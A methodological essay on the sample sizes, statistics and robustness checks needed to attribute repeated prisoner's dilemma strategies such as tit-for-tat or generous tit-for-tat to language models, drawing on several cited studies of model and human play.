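Only the rounds directly after an opponent's defection can show immediate forgiveness. A thousand rounds of mutual cooperation contain no such rounds, so the total number of moves in a study is a poor indicator of how well it measures forgiveness.

Suppose a model retaliates in all 30 rounds that follow a defection. If its true rate of forgiveness is *f*, the chance of seeing no forgiveness is (1 − *f*)^30. This chance is 5 percent when *f* is 9.5 percent, so 9.5 percent is the upper 95 percent bound on *f*. Dividing 3 by the number of rounds approximates the bound, and gives 10 percent here. A model that never forgave in these rounds could therefore still forgive almost one defection in ten.

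That calculation assumes 30 independent rounds. If the rounds came from three episodes, and the model treats every defection within an episode alike, there are only three independent observations and the bound rises to 63 percent.

Comparing two models takes far more data. The usual aim is 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm if it doesn't. For true rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of rounds needed per model is approximately

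*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

For rates of 5 and 10 percent, this is 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09)/0.0025, or about 430 rounds after a defection for each model. If a scripted opponent defects once per episode, that means 430 episodes. If it defects four times and the correlation between the model's responses is 0.5, the design effect is 2.5, so the experimenter needs about 1,080 such rounds, or 270 episodes.

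### Tit-for-tat or generous tit-for-tat

Suppose TFT and GTFT are equally likely at first and the researcher wants odds of 20 to 1 in favor of TFT. With a 10 percent error rate, TFT retaliates with probability 0.9 and a GTFT player that forgives one defection in three with probability 0.633, as in the six-round example. Each retaliation therefore multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.633 = 1.42, and the number needed in a row is

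ln 20 / ln 1.42 = 3.00/0.351 = 8.5, or 9 in whole rounds.

The same steps for a GTFT player that forgives one defection in ten give a much longer run:

| | GTFT forgives one in three | GTFT forgives one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| GTFT's chance of retaliating | 63.3% | 82% |
| Factor for TFT from each retaliation | 1.42 | 1.10 |
| Straight retaliations needed for 20 to 1 | 9 | 33 |
| Factor for GTFT from each forgiveness | 3.67 | 1.8 |
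| Defections needed on average if the player uses TFT | about 16 | about 120 |

The last row matters more for planning because a TFT player with a 10 percent error rate would complete 33 straight retaliations only 3 percent of the time, and each slip looks like forgiveness. If the analysis allows for slips, each opportunity raises the log odds by an average of 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.82) − 0.1 × ln(0.18/0.1) = 0.025, so reaching ln 20 takes about 120 opportunities. A more consistent player would need fewer, about 53 at the 3 percent error rate that Anwar and Georgalos estimated for GPT-5.2 in games without chat.

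For many purposes, it is enough to report that the model retaliates, resumes cooperation, and forgives less than a stated percentage of defections. This takes much less data than distinguishing TFT from a GTFT player that forgives one defection in ten.

### A mixture or one probabilistic strategy

GTFT with *g* = 0.5 has the same pooled rate of forgiveness as an equal mixture of TFT and ALLC episodes. Game theorists call GTFT a behavior strategy and the mixture a mixed strategy. SFEM can compare the two, but counting the forgiven defections in each episode often shows the difference. The table gives the share of episodes with each count when an opponent defects four times per episode and players slip in 10 percent of rounds.

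| Defections forgiven | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT or ALLC, chosen for each episode | 33% | 15% | 5% | 15% | 33% |
| Forgiveness with probability 0.5 each time | 6% | 25% | 38% | 25% | 6% |

The model treats all four defections alike in 66 percent of episodes under the mixture and 12.5 percent under the probabilistic strategy, or about 13 episodes in 20 against 2 or 3. The within-episode correlation, which only widened the earlier intervals, distinguishes the two strategies here because it is 0.64 for the mixture and zero for the probabilistic strategy. Episodes with only one defection can't contribute to this comparison, however many there are.

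Other rules can create a correlation. A player that forgives the first defection and punishes the rest will forgive exactly once in every episode, which fits neither row. The researcher should check whether forgiveness depends on the order of the defections before choosing between the two descriptions. It also helps to know whether the model can read its earlier traces, because a plan it chose by chance in round 1 can then last for the whole episode. If the model sees only past moves, it has to choose again every round. Running the game both ways would show whether access to earlier traces raises the correlation.

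Economists have argued over the same question about people. Breitmoser (2015), in *Cooperation, but No Reciprocity*, used a strategy called Semi-Grim to describe human play in four experiments. Semi-Grim players cooperate after mutual cooperation (CC), defect after mutual defection (DD), and randomize after CD or DC. On average, cooperation rates were roughly 0.9 after CC, 0.3 after CD and DC, and 0.1 after DD.

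Averages can't establish that individuals randomize, since a mixture of people playing different fixed strategies could produce the same averages. Backhaus and Breitmoser (2022), in *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested whether such mixtures explain almost 145,000 decisions by more than 1,900 people in 12 experiments. They searched 1,046 combinations of fixed strategies, let people switch strategies between games, and chose the best combination for each experimental condition without a penalty for having searched so many. Those combinations still fitted significantly worse than a mixture of one type that almost always defects and two types that randomize after rounds in which only one player cooperated (CD or DC).

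Their simplest argument is that people cooperated about 30 percent of the time after the CD outcome, whereas ALLD, GRIM and TFT, which earlier research had found to account for most human play, all defect after it. Slips are an unlikely explanation, because people departed from mutual cooperation in only 3 to 6 percent of rounds. A minority who always forgive could also produce that much cooperation, but earlier estimates had found few such players.

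Backhaus and Breitmoser also tested players individually. In the first half of the sessions, only about a quarter of those with at least five moves after CD differed significantly from a 50–50 coin. This is limited evidence that the others chose at random, because a player with only five moves had to make the same choice every time to count as different. A player who always intends to defect but slips 10 percent of the time would defect on all five moves in only 59 percent of cases.

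Small samples can also mislead in the opposite direction. In another of their examples, 100 people each toss a fair coin four times, and a standard clustering program groups them by their share of heads. The program found at least three groups in every simulation, typically including one with about 15 percent heads and another with about 85 percent, although all the coins were identical. A researcher who clusters language-model episodes by their forgiveness rates could mistakenly find "forgiving" and "vengeful" modes in the same way. Their method avoids this by including the number of tosses in the likelihood.

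In simulations with 50 players and 20 moves each after the opening rounds, that method correctly classified fixed strategies as fixed 93 percent of the time and almost never misclassified them as Semi-Grim. But the simulated players used only strategies on the candidate list. Backhaus and Breitmoser discuss simulations by Romero and Rosokha that included players whose strategies were missing from the list, and some of those players were labeled Semi-Grim. A good fit to a probabilistic strategy may therefore mean the researcher left out a deterministic one.

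### Language models as random players

Language models are poor at the randomizing that GTFT requires. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, asked models to draw values from simple distributions in separate calls. When asked to pick a digit from 0 to 9 with equal probability, Qwen3 and Gemini models all strongly favored some digits. Changing the temperature, the setting that controls how varied a model's output is, did not fix this. With its reasoning phase switched off, Qwen3 answered 42 every time it had to choose a number from 1 to 100.

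In a test closer to a game, a model had to choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability, so that an attacker couldn't predict its choice. Gu and colleagues repeated the request 1,024 times. An attacker who chose the least-inspected server would succeed 75 percent of the time against a guard that chose uniformly at random, 96.6 percent against Gemini 3 Flash, and 99.9 percent against Gemini 3.1 Pro, which left one server almost entirely unguarded. The models could identify equal probabilities as the best strategy but failed to carry it out.

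These tests used uniform and bell-shaped distributions, so they don't show what happens when a model intends to forgive 10 percent of defections. But they do give a good reason not to take that number from the trace. A model that writes "10 percent" might forgive 1 percent of defections, or 30 percent, and only repeated play can show which. Its moves may still vary enough to fit a probabilistic strategy with a different probability.

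The same model may also randomize differently within one long conversation. When Gu and colleagues showed a model all its earlier draws, its choices became much closer to uniform, but it tended to avoid values it had just picked. A model that can see its own moves might space out its acts of forgiveness, and so forgive twice in a row less often than GTFT would.

Experimenters can separate a model's intention to randomize from its ability to do so by supplying a random number. Frontier models could convert random input into samples from a required distribution. If each round's prompt includes a new random number from 1 to 100, a model whose strategy is to forgive one defection in ten can forgive whenever the number is 10 or lower. Supplying the number may itself lead a model to consider randomizing when it otherwise wouldn't have, so experimenters also need a comparison without the number.

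### Testing whether traces add information

Moves that look random to an observer may still have reasons behind them. Backhaus and Breitmoser make this point about people, who usually regard their choices as deliberate even when an observer can best describe them with a probability. If a model forgives 20 percent of defections, its traces might predict which ones it forgives. Researchers can test this without editing the traces.

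The researcher divides the data into training episodes and test episodes. Each episode goes entirely into one set, since a predictor trained on round 4 of a game has an unfair advantage in round 5 of the same game. The researcher trains one predictor to forecast moves from the history alone, and another to forecast them from the history plus the codes that coders assigned to the traces after the stated decisions were removed. The researcher then compares the two predictors' errors on the test episodes.

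Log loss, a common measure of prediction error, is the average of −ln(probability given to the move that the model actually made). Suppose the test episodes contain 200 rounds after a defection and the model forgives in 40 of them. A predictor that uses only this rate gives forgiveness a 20 percent chance in every round and has a log loss of 0.50. Coders find the idea of rebuilding trust in the traces for 50 of the 200 rounds. The model forgave in 30 of those 50 rounds and in 10 of the other 150. A predictor that had learned these rates from the training episodes would forecast 60 percent and 6.7 percent, and its log loss would be 0.35. The traces would therefore have reduced log loss by 0.15, and resampling the test episodes gives an interval for that improvement.

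The history-only predictor needs access to all past moves and the round number, along with the payoffs and the chance of the game ending if those vary. If it uses only the last move, a trace that mentions two earlier defections will seem informative merely because it repeats part of the record. The researcher can check the result by shuffling the trace codes among rounds with the same history. The improvement in prediction should then disappear, because the codes are no longer paired with their own moves.

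Cutting the final sentences of a trace should remove most decisions, because Tirapongprasert and colleagues found that the intended move typically settled near the end. But some traces announce a choice earlier and then defend it. Researchers can avoid this problem by predicting a later move. They add the current move to the history and test whether the current trace improves the forecast for the next round or the next defection. The trace should improve that forecast if it contains a plan for future rounds, but not if it only announces the current move.

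No study described so far has run this full test on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, though Tirapongprasert and colleagues come close. Their model's answers often changed greatly between the start and the end of its trace, but a model answering without reasoning is a weak history-only predictor. Against ALLC, the average probability of defection after reasoning rose from 0.60 in the first ten rounds to 0.92 in the next ten and 0.98 in the last ten. A simple statistical predictor could learn that pattern from the moves, in which case the traces would add little to its predictions.

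In most conditions, good moves were also more common in rounds where the model believed more strongly in the correct opponent at the end of its trace. The history could explain this too. In the TFT games, belief in the correct opponent fell from 0.56 in the first ten rounds to 0.43 in the last ten, while the probability of defecting rose from 0.55 to 0.73. The accumulating mutual defections could have caused both changes. Comparing traces written after the same history would rule out that explanation.

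Held-out data also help researchers choose between descriptions of the moves themselves. Montero-Porras and colleagues chose the number of hidden states in their models of human players by testing each version on sequences they hadn't used to fit it. A researcher who chooses trace categories this way needs a third set of episodes for the final result, because the winning categories will have benefited from luck in the second set.

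The codes may fail to improve the forecast even if the traces contain useful information, because coder errors make any real relationship look weaker and the categories can miss the part of the trace that matters. The result therefore applies only to those codes, not to everything a reader might find in the text.

### Many comparisons and categories chosen in advance

A researcher who tests enough categories will find one that seems to predict the moves. With 17 categories, the number that Kundu and colleagues used for justifications, there is a 58 percent chance that at least one will pass a 5 percent significance test even if none is related to the moves (assuming the tests are independent). Comparing each pair of the 25 models in Affonso takes 300 tests, about 15 of which would be false alarms if the models were identical.

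The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. For 300 comparisons, this raises the number of rounds needed to separate 5 from 10 percent forgiveness from about 430 to about 1,170 per model. The less strict Holm version compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. It gives the same protection against false alarms as Bonferroni and never finds fewer differences.

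Stricter significance thresholds produce fewer false positives but make real differences easier to miss. This matters for Breitmoser's claim of "no reciprocity", that people are as likely to cooperate after CD as after DC. Backhaus and Breitmoser compared the two rates in each half of 12 experiments. Four of the 24 comparisons showed a difference at the 5 percent level, but only one did at the stricter 0.2 percent level, and they took this as support for the Semi-Grim pattern.

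All four differences were in the direction of reciprocity. *Cooperation, but no reciprocity* (Breitmoser 2013), a working-paper version of the 2015 article, reports regression estimates in which cooperation was more common after DC than after CD in 16 of 17 experimental conditions. If the two rates were equal, a split that uneven would occur less than once in 3,000 tries. The split is more even in the paper's table of averages of individual players' rates, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But a collection of non-significant differences isn't evidence that two rates are equal. A researcher who wants to claim that two models forgive equally often should state what range of differences would count as equal and show that the interval for the difference lies within it.

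Choosing the categories and strategies before looking at the test data avoids much of the problem. Backhaus and Breitmoser did something similar when they set the probabilities in advance at 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, taken from the earlier study. Even without adjustment, a model using them fitted at least slightly better than the best fixed strategies they could find. This is more convincing than a close fit from probabilities chosen afterwards. With language models, a researcher can explore 50 episodes freely, write down the rules and codes that seem promising, and then generate new episodes to test them.

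### What published designs can support

The main studies divided their effort in very different ways.

| Study | Repetitions | Rounds per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Payne and Alloui-Cros | One tournament per set of conditions, with many matches in each | About 1 to 10 on average |
| Affonso, 16 mostly cheaper models | Five trials per pairing in each game | Mostly 10 |
| Affonso, nine stronger models | One trial per scripted opponent in each game | Mostly 10 |
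| Tirapongprasert and colleagues | 50 games per opponent | 30 |
| Pal and colleagues, single-round tests | 50 separate answers per previous outcome | 1 |

The number of independent observations in a tournament depends on the claim being tested. Payne and Alloui-Cros recorded about 1,030 opening moves by Gemini in the tournament with a 75 percent chance of ending, which is plenty for estimating how often it opened with cooperation. But Gemini's growth from 2 copies to 16 is a single outcome. Luck in the first phase changes which players survive to the second, so the five phases aren't independent repetitions. Only new tournaments under the same conditions could show how often Gemini would dominate.

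A large dataset can also contain very few observations for a particular rate. In the same tournament, GPT-4o mini's rate of cooperation after being exploited was 0.167, based on only six opportunities. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.4 to 64 percent, so the data don't support reporting the rate to three decimal places.

Affonso acknowledges that one trial per cell limits the precision of the figures for the nine stronger models. This design is reasonable for estimating an average over many opponents, because new opponents create more varied histories than repeated games against the same one. But it can't show whether a model responds differently to two particular opponents, because the results of one game against each could differ by chance.

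The paper reports Wilson intervals, a standard method for proportions that assumes independent observations. Each model has between 56 and 616 trials in the cooperation games. For a model with 56 trials of ten rounds and a cooperation rate of 71.5 percent, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points if every round counts separately and 12 if every trial counts once. If rounds in the same trial have a correlation of 0.5, it is about 9. The 70-point gap between GPT-5 Nano at 1.5 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 at 71.5 percent is much larger than any of these margins.

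The study had too few rounds to support the finer labels. Claude Opus 4.6, labelled a strict reciprocator, and Gemini 3 Pro, labelled a grudge-holder, differed by 1.7 percentage points in how often they forgave, with a margin of error of 3.9 points even if every round is independent. Distinguishing true rates of 4.5 and 2.8 percent with 80 percent power would take around 1,900 rounds after a defection for each model, more than ten times as many as the study had.

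Affonso planned about 57,900 trials across two designs, but the dataset contains 51,906. For anyone reusing the data, counting the trials in each cell is therefore safer than relying on the plan.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues calculated the intervals for their comparison of beliefs and moves by resampling whole games, which is the right unit. Their 50 games per opponent are enough to establish large effects, such as the increase in defection against ALLC, but would not distinguish a 5 percent forgiveness rate from a 10 percent one unless each game contained many defections and the model's responses to them were nearly independent.

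Pal and colleagues avoided clustering by asking for one move per call, but 50 answers still leave considerable uncertainty. Llama 3.3 70B forgave 13 times in 50, which gives a 95 percent interval of about 16 to 40 percent. GPT-4o matched GRIM exactly, but forgiving 0 times in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to 6 percent. Asking for one move per call is the most efficient of the five designs for estimating how a model responds to a known history, but it can't show whether the model keeps to one strategy through an episode.

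### A reporting checklist

A study that attributes a strategy to a language model should report:

- the number of episodes for each model, opponent and condition, and whether any text or memory carried over between rounds or episodes
- the number of rounds behind each conditional rate, and the number of episodes they came from
- intervals based on episodes, with an exact upper bound for any behavior that never occurred
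- the smallest difference between models that the design had a good chance of detecting
- the candidate strategies and trace categories, and which of them the researchers chose before seeing the data
- the number of comparisons they made, including those that found nothing, and any correction they applied
- how acts of forgiveness were spread across episodes, if the claim involves a probabilistic strategy
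- the accuracy of predictions on new episodes with and without the trace codes, and how the researchers removed the stated decision
- the complete moves and traces, with episode numbers, so that others can repeat the resampling

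## Whether the strategy survives a change of wording, payoffs or model version

A researcher who runs hundreds of episodes has usually still tested only one prompt, one set of payoffs and one version of a model. Researchers disagree about how far the results extend. Affonso writes that models bring "strategic personalities" to their interactions. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, compared six models in rock-paper-scissors and the prisoner's dilemma, and concluded that models from the same family share a "strategic signature".

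Other results suggest that a model's play depends largely on the prompt. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions they chose heavily influence how a model plays, and Han and colleagues changed models' play just by multiplying the payoffs or translating the prompt. If play does depend largely on the prompt, a trace that mentions tit-for-tat may reflect the prompt more than the model.

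### Early checks on GPT-4

GPT-4's refusal to resume cooperation after a single defection is the classic example of an apparently lasting style. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) paired GPT-4 with a program that defected in round 1 and cooperated in the other nine rounds. GPT-4 cooperated in round 1 and defected in the rest. A tit-for-tat player would have resumed cooperating in round 3, and both players would have cooperated in eight of the ten rounds.

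Akata and colleagues then varied the prompt. They changed the order of the options and the letters that stood for the moves, and called the payoffs points, dollars or coins. They also tried two cover stories, explicit goals and longer games. Both players cooperated in at most 10 percent of rounds for every combination of letters and units except two that used coins. The researchers concluded that the unforgiving play did not depend on a particular prompt.

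This is good evidence about one behavior of one model, although the result with coins shows that even the choice of unit can matter. The researchers set the temperature to zero, which makes a model give nearly the same answer every time, so repeating a prompt would have added little. They also asked for a one-letter answer, so the checks don't show whether a stated strategy would have been equally stable.

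Changing the order of the options also showed that some models had no strategy. Several smaller open models chose the first option listed more than 95 percent of the time. Such a model looks like ALLC if the prompt lists cooperation first and like ALLD if it lists defection first.

GPT-4 started cooperating again when the prompt said that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. This addition changes more than the wording, because a defection that may have been an accident is weaker evidence of a hostile partner.

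### Familiar words with swapped payoffs

The clearest evidence for the opposing side is Ong's experiment, in which GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo always opened with "cooperate" if the prompt named the game, even when swapped payoffs made "defect" the better move for both players. Besides the version with the moves X and Y, Ong tested one that omitted the game's name but kept the prisoners and the words "cooperate" and "defect". The table shows how often GPT-4o opened with "defect" or Y.

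| Wording | Written reasoning | Standard payoffs | Swapped payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cooperate" and "defect", game not named | No | 0% | 70% |
| "Cooperate" and "defect", game not named | Yes | 0% | 35% |
| X and Y | No | 25% | 70% |
| X and Y | Yes | 5% | 100% |

A model that follows the payoffs should choose "defect" much more often after the swap. With the familiar words, GPT-4o chose "defect" less often when it reasoned first. Ong suggests that reasoning may make a model rely more on its presumptions.

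Each figure comes from only 20 runs, so the comparison is between 14 runs and 7. If reasoning made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 6 percent of the time. With X and Y, reasoning instead raised the count from 14 runs to all 20. Reasoning seems to help when the wording is unfamiliar, and it may hurt when the wording brings a famous game to mind. The X and Y prompt also called the game a "competition" and replaced years in prison with lost dollars, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

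Mistral-Nemo barely responded to the swap under the familiar words, but it chose Y in 75 to 90 percent of runs with the neutral words. One of its other rates, 0.11, isn't possible with 20 runs, so Ong probably had to discard one or two outputs.

When the game's name was left out, GPT-4o still identified the game in its reasoning. It stated the two mutual outcomes correctly, but for the case where only one player defects it wrongly gave the standard result, in which the defector goes free and the cooperator serves five years. Ong attributes the choice to cooperate to this error. But on those numbers, defecting is better whatever the partner does (0 years instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, 1 instead of 5 if the partner defects), so the error can't justify cooperating. It seems more likely that the model was following the usual advice to open with cooperation.

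A coder reading traces would label a model TFT if it cites tit-for-tat and then chooses "cooperate", because the words and the move agree. But if two such players kept copying each other under the swapped payoffs, both would serve three years in every round when they could have served one.

With the standard payoffs, nobody can tell whether a model that mentions tit-for-tat has worked out that reciprocity works or has recognized the game and recalled its usual strategy. Swapping the payoffs distinguishes these two cases. GPT-4o passed this test in one trace from the X and Y version, where it described choosing Y as a way to test "cooperation", a word not in the prompt.

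### Changing labels and payoffs separately

In *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) changed the labels and the payoffs separately and then together. They took the new labels and payoffs from the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone.

| Outcome for the player | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
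|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate (hunt the stag) | 4 | 6 |
| Only the partner cooperates | 6 | 4 |
| Only the player cooperates | 1 | 1 |
| Both defect (hunt hares) | 2 | 2 |

With the stag-hunt payoffs, cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator, and defecting is still the best reply to a defector. Models played 16 rounds against simple programs and against copies of themselves.

When only the labels changed, the stronger models played much as before. Mistral Large earned less, adapted later and varied more between prompting styles. Changing the payoffs revealed larger differences. Many models moved toward mutual cooperation, some only after several rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1 often failed to take advantage of the new payoffs.

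The label test is less demanding than Ong's. The new labels come from the stag hunt, where hunting the stag is the cooperative choice, so a model that merely recognized them could keep cooperating without looking at the payoffs. We also learn little from the payoff test about models that were already cooperating. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B cooperated with their own copies in every round of the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, so cooperating again in the stag hunt would fit either explanation.

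Claude Sonnet 4's caution is consistent with both views, since it could be a lasting wariness or a failure to work out the new payoffs. The sample is also small, with five episodes per pairing for most players and two for those that chose each move by majority vote. A behavior that never appears in five episodes could still have a true rate of up to 45 percent.

### A game in which cooperation is always best

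A control game can show whether a model's stated reason applies where it should. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) paired a 20-round prisoner's dilemma with a control game. It presented both games as a choice between two investment projects, green (cooperate) and blue (defect). Before playing, each model learned whether its partner had a cooperative, competitive or unknown reputation. The partner was a program that played either generously or exploitatively and showed a facial expression after each round.

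In the control, called the harmony game, a cooperator earns 8 points if the partner cooperates and 7 if the partner defects, while a defector earns 7 and 3 in the same two cases. Cooperating is therefore better whatever the partner does, so reputation, past moves and facial expressions should not affect the choice.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated only about 60 percent of the time, over five episodes in each of 18 conditions (90 per model). They mostly cooperated with generous partners and often defected against exploitative ones. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash cooperated in every round, with one episode per condition. Eighteen episodes without a defection are still compatible with a defection in up to 15 percent of episodes, so they don't show that a model never defects, but the newer models clearly cooperated more. De Melo and colleagues caution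 that the newer models also differ in training and size, so their built-in reasoning may not be the cause.

The next table shows which move each of three stated reasons calls for when the partner has just defected and looks likely to defect again.

| Stated reason | Prisoner's dilemma | Harmony game |
|---|---|---|
| "I want to protect my own points" | Defect | Cooperate |
| "I copy my partner's last move" | Defect | Defect |
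| "I want the highest total for both of us" | Cooperate | Cooperate |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the first two reasons lead to the same move, so the move can't show which one the model is acting on. In the harmony game, they lead to different moves. GPT-4o wrote there that after mutual defection it was "likely safer" to defect again. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that defecting would guarantee it at least 7 points, although it would earn 3 if the partner defected too. Both models cited safety while their play matched the partner's. When the same models say they defect in the prisoner's dilemma to protect their points, defecting does protect their points, but that may still not be why they defect.

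The control can also test stated reasons for cooperating. A model that says it cooperates because that is best for both players should cooperate throughout the harmony game, even with a hostile partner. Any defection is strong evidence against the stated reason, but consistent cooperation is weaker evidence for it, since a purely selfish player would cooperate as well.

The last round of the prisoner's dilemma helps with that ambiguity, because cooperating then can't earn anything later. Against generous partners, GPT-5.2 cooperated in the last round in none of 90 episodes, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in all 90. If both had written that they cooperated to keep their partner cooperating, that reason would fit GPT-5.2's play but couldn't explain Claude's cooperation in the last round.

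### Changes between model versions

Affonso's figures show that a company's models can change quickly. Across the cooperation games, the rate for OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano. The rate for Google's Flash models rose from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 56.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. All of these models played against the same pool of opponents, so a different mix of opponents is not an obvious explanation.

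The OpenAI comparison mixes two sizes of model, because Nano is smaller than Mini. Among the Minis alone, the cooperation rate still fell sharply, from 50.3 to 38.5 and then to 6.3 percent. Defection nearly doubled between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, from about 50 to 94 percent. Affonso warns that a company moving from the first to the second would get a model that defects 33 times as often, but 33 is the ratio between the cooperation rates of GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano.

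Some models changed very little between versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 all cooperated between 69.0 and 71.5 percent of the time. This is the best evidence in the data that a model family has its own style, but it covers only one version change in each line. Georgousis and colleagues found a sharp change between two earlier versions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet always cooperated with its copies, while Claude Sonnet 4 mostly defected when its reasoning phase was on.

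The same model version can play differently in two experiments. Claude Sonnet 4 cooperated throughout Pal and colleagues' games, which were shorter and used a different prompt, so neither "cooperator" nor "defector" describes the model in general.

A strategy label therefore applies to a dated version of a model under stated conditions. The product name alone is often too vague. The model that de Melo and colleagues call Gemini 3 was a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash. Half of their Claude Sonnet 4.6 episodes in the prisoner's dilemma used the maximum reasoning setting, and half used the next highest. A more useful label would be, for example, that the August 6, 2024 version of GPT-4o, at temperature 1 and without a written rationale, resumes cooperation after one defection in 20-round games with given payoffs.

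### Changes that should affect play

Defenders of lasting strategies have a good reply to some of this evidence. A sensible player takes the payoffs and the length of the game into account, so changing them should change its play. Let *R* be the payoff for mutual cooperation, *T* the payoff for exploiting a cooperator, *P* the payoff for mutual defection and *w* the chance that the game ends after each round. Cooperating with a GRIM partner pays at least as well as defecting when

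*w* ≤ (*R* − *P*) / (*T* − *P*).

With the standard payoffs, the limit is 50 percent. Rescaling the payoffs, as Han and colleagues did, or adding the same number to each doesn't change the limit. The formula therefore can't justify the changes that Huynh and colleagues saw with larger payoffs, where GPT-4o and Mistral Large moved in opposite directions.

By contrast, a player can have a strategy and still cooperate more or less often when *w* changes. Zheng and colleagues modeled their experiment on an earlier one with people, in which *R* was 65, *T* was 100 and *P* was 35, so the limit was about 46 percent. People cooperated 9 percent of the time when the game was certain to end after one round, 27 percent when the chance of ending was 50 percent, and 38 percent when it was 25 percent. Zheng and colleagues found that language models also cooperated more when the game might continue, but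 adjusted less than people did.

Too much stability can count against a strategic interpretation. GPT-4 played the same way in the last round as in earlier ones, and Akata and colleagues report that varying the chance of another round made no difference either. Defecting whether or not more rounds are likely suggests that the model wasn't taking future rounds into account.

A shift in play counts directly against a strategy only if the change that caused it is irrelevant to the game. Irrelevant changes include new letters for the options, a different order for them, a faithful paraphrase and an accurate translation, though some models handle translation better than others. *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025) reports fairly similar results across languages for Llama 3 and GPT-4o, with exceptions. Cover stories are harder to classify, since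 a story about rivals may give a player reason to expect defection. For relevant changes, the researcher should predict beforehand how play will shift. If a model's stated reason for cooperating is that the game is long, for example, it should cooperate less in a shorter one.

### A test of stability

A stability test repeats the same estimate under several irrelevant changes and checks whether the results differ by more than chance would explain. Suppose an experimenter writes eight paraphrases of a prompt and runs 50 episodes with each, in which the opponent defects once and then returns to cooperation. The invented figures below give the share of episodes in which each of two models resumes cooperation.

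| Paraphrase | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 84% | 76% | 82% | 78% | 86% | 74% | 80% | 80% |
| Model B | 100% | 98% | 96% | 100% | 40% | 94% | 92% | 20% | 80% |

Both models resume 80 percent of the time overall. With 50 episodes per paraphrase, chance alone would give the eight rates a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or 5.7 percentage points. Model A's rates have a standard deviation of 4 points, so there is no sign that the wording matters. Model B's have one of 31 points. In general,

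variance due to conditions = variance of the condition averages − (variance between episodes within a condition / episodes per condition).

For model B, nearly all the variance is due to the wording. It almost always resumes under six paraphrases and usually doesn't under the other two, so "resumes 80 percent of the time" would be a poor description of it.

For a claim about paraphrases in general, the margin of error on model B's average is about 26 points, because only eight paraphrases were tested. It would be about 4 points if all 400 episodes could be treated as independent. Testing more paraphrases would reduce the margin, but running more episodes with the same eight would hardly change it.

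The experimenter can repeat the procedure with new letters, rescaled payoffs and different opponents. Affonso's trials already use six pairs of letters in random order, so anyone with the data could compare the letter pairs now. Affonso also registered tests of cover stories and stated goals, but did not run them at scale.

Comparing strategies across opponents takes more care because different opponents create different histories. In de Melo and colleagues' analysis, TFT usually fitted the newer models best against exploitative partners, and ALLC fitted them best against generous ones, unless the partner had a competitive reputation. This difference need not mean the models changed strategy, because TFT and ALLC play identically against a partner that always rewards cooperation. A fair comparison uses responses to the same history, whichever opponent produced it.

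Coders should label the traces from every condition too. If model B wrote "tit-for-tat" under all eight paraphrases, the phrase would not help predict when it resumes cooperating. If it wrote "grim trigger" under paraphrases 5 and 8, its traces would reflect a real difference in its play, even though the prompt's wording caused it.
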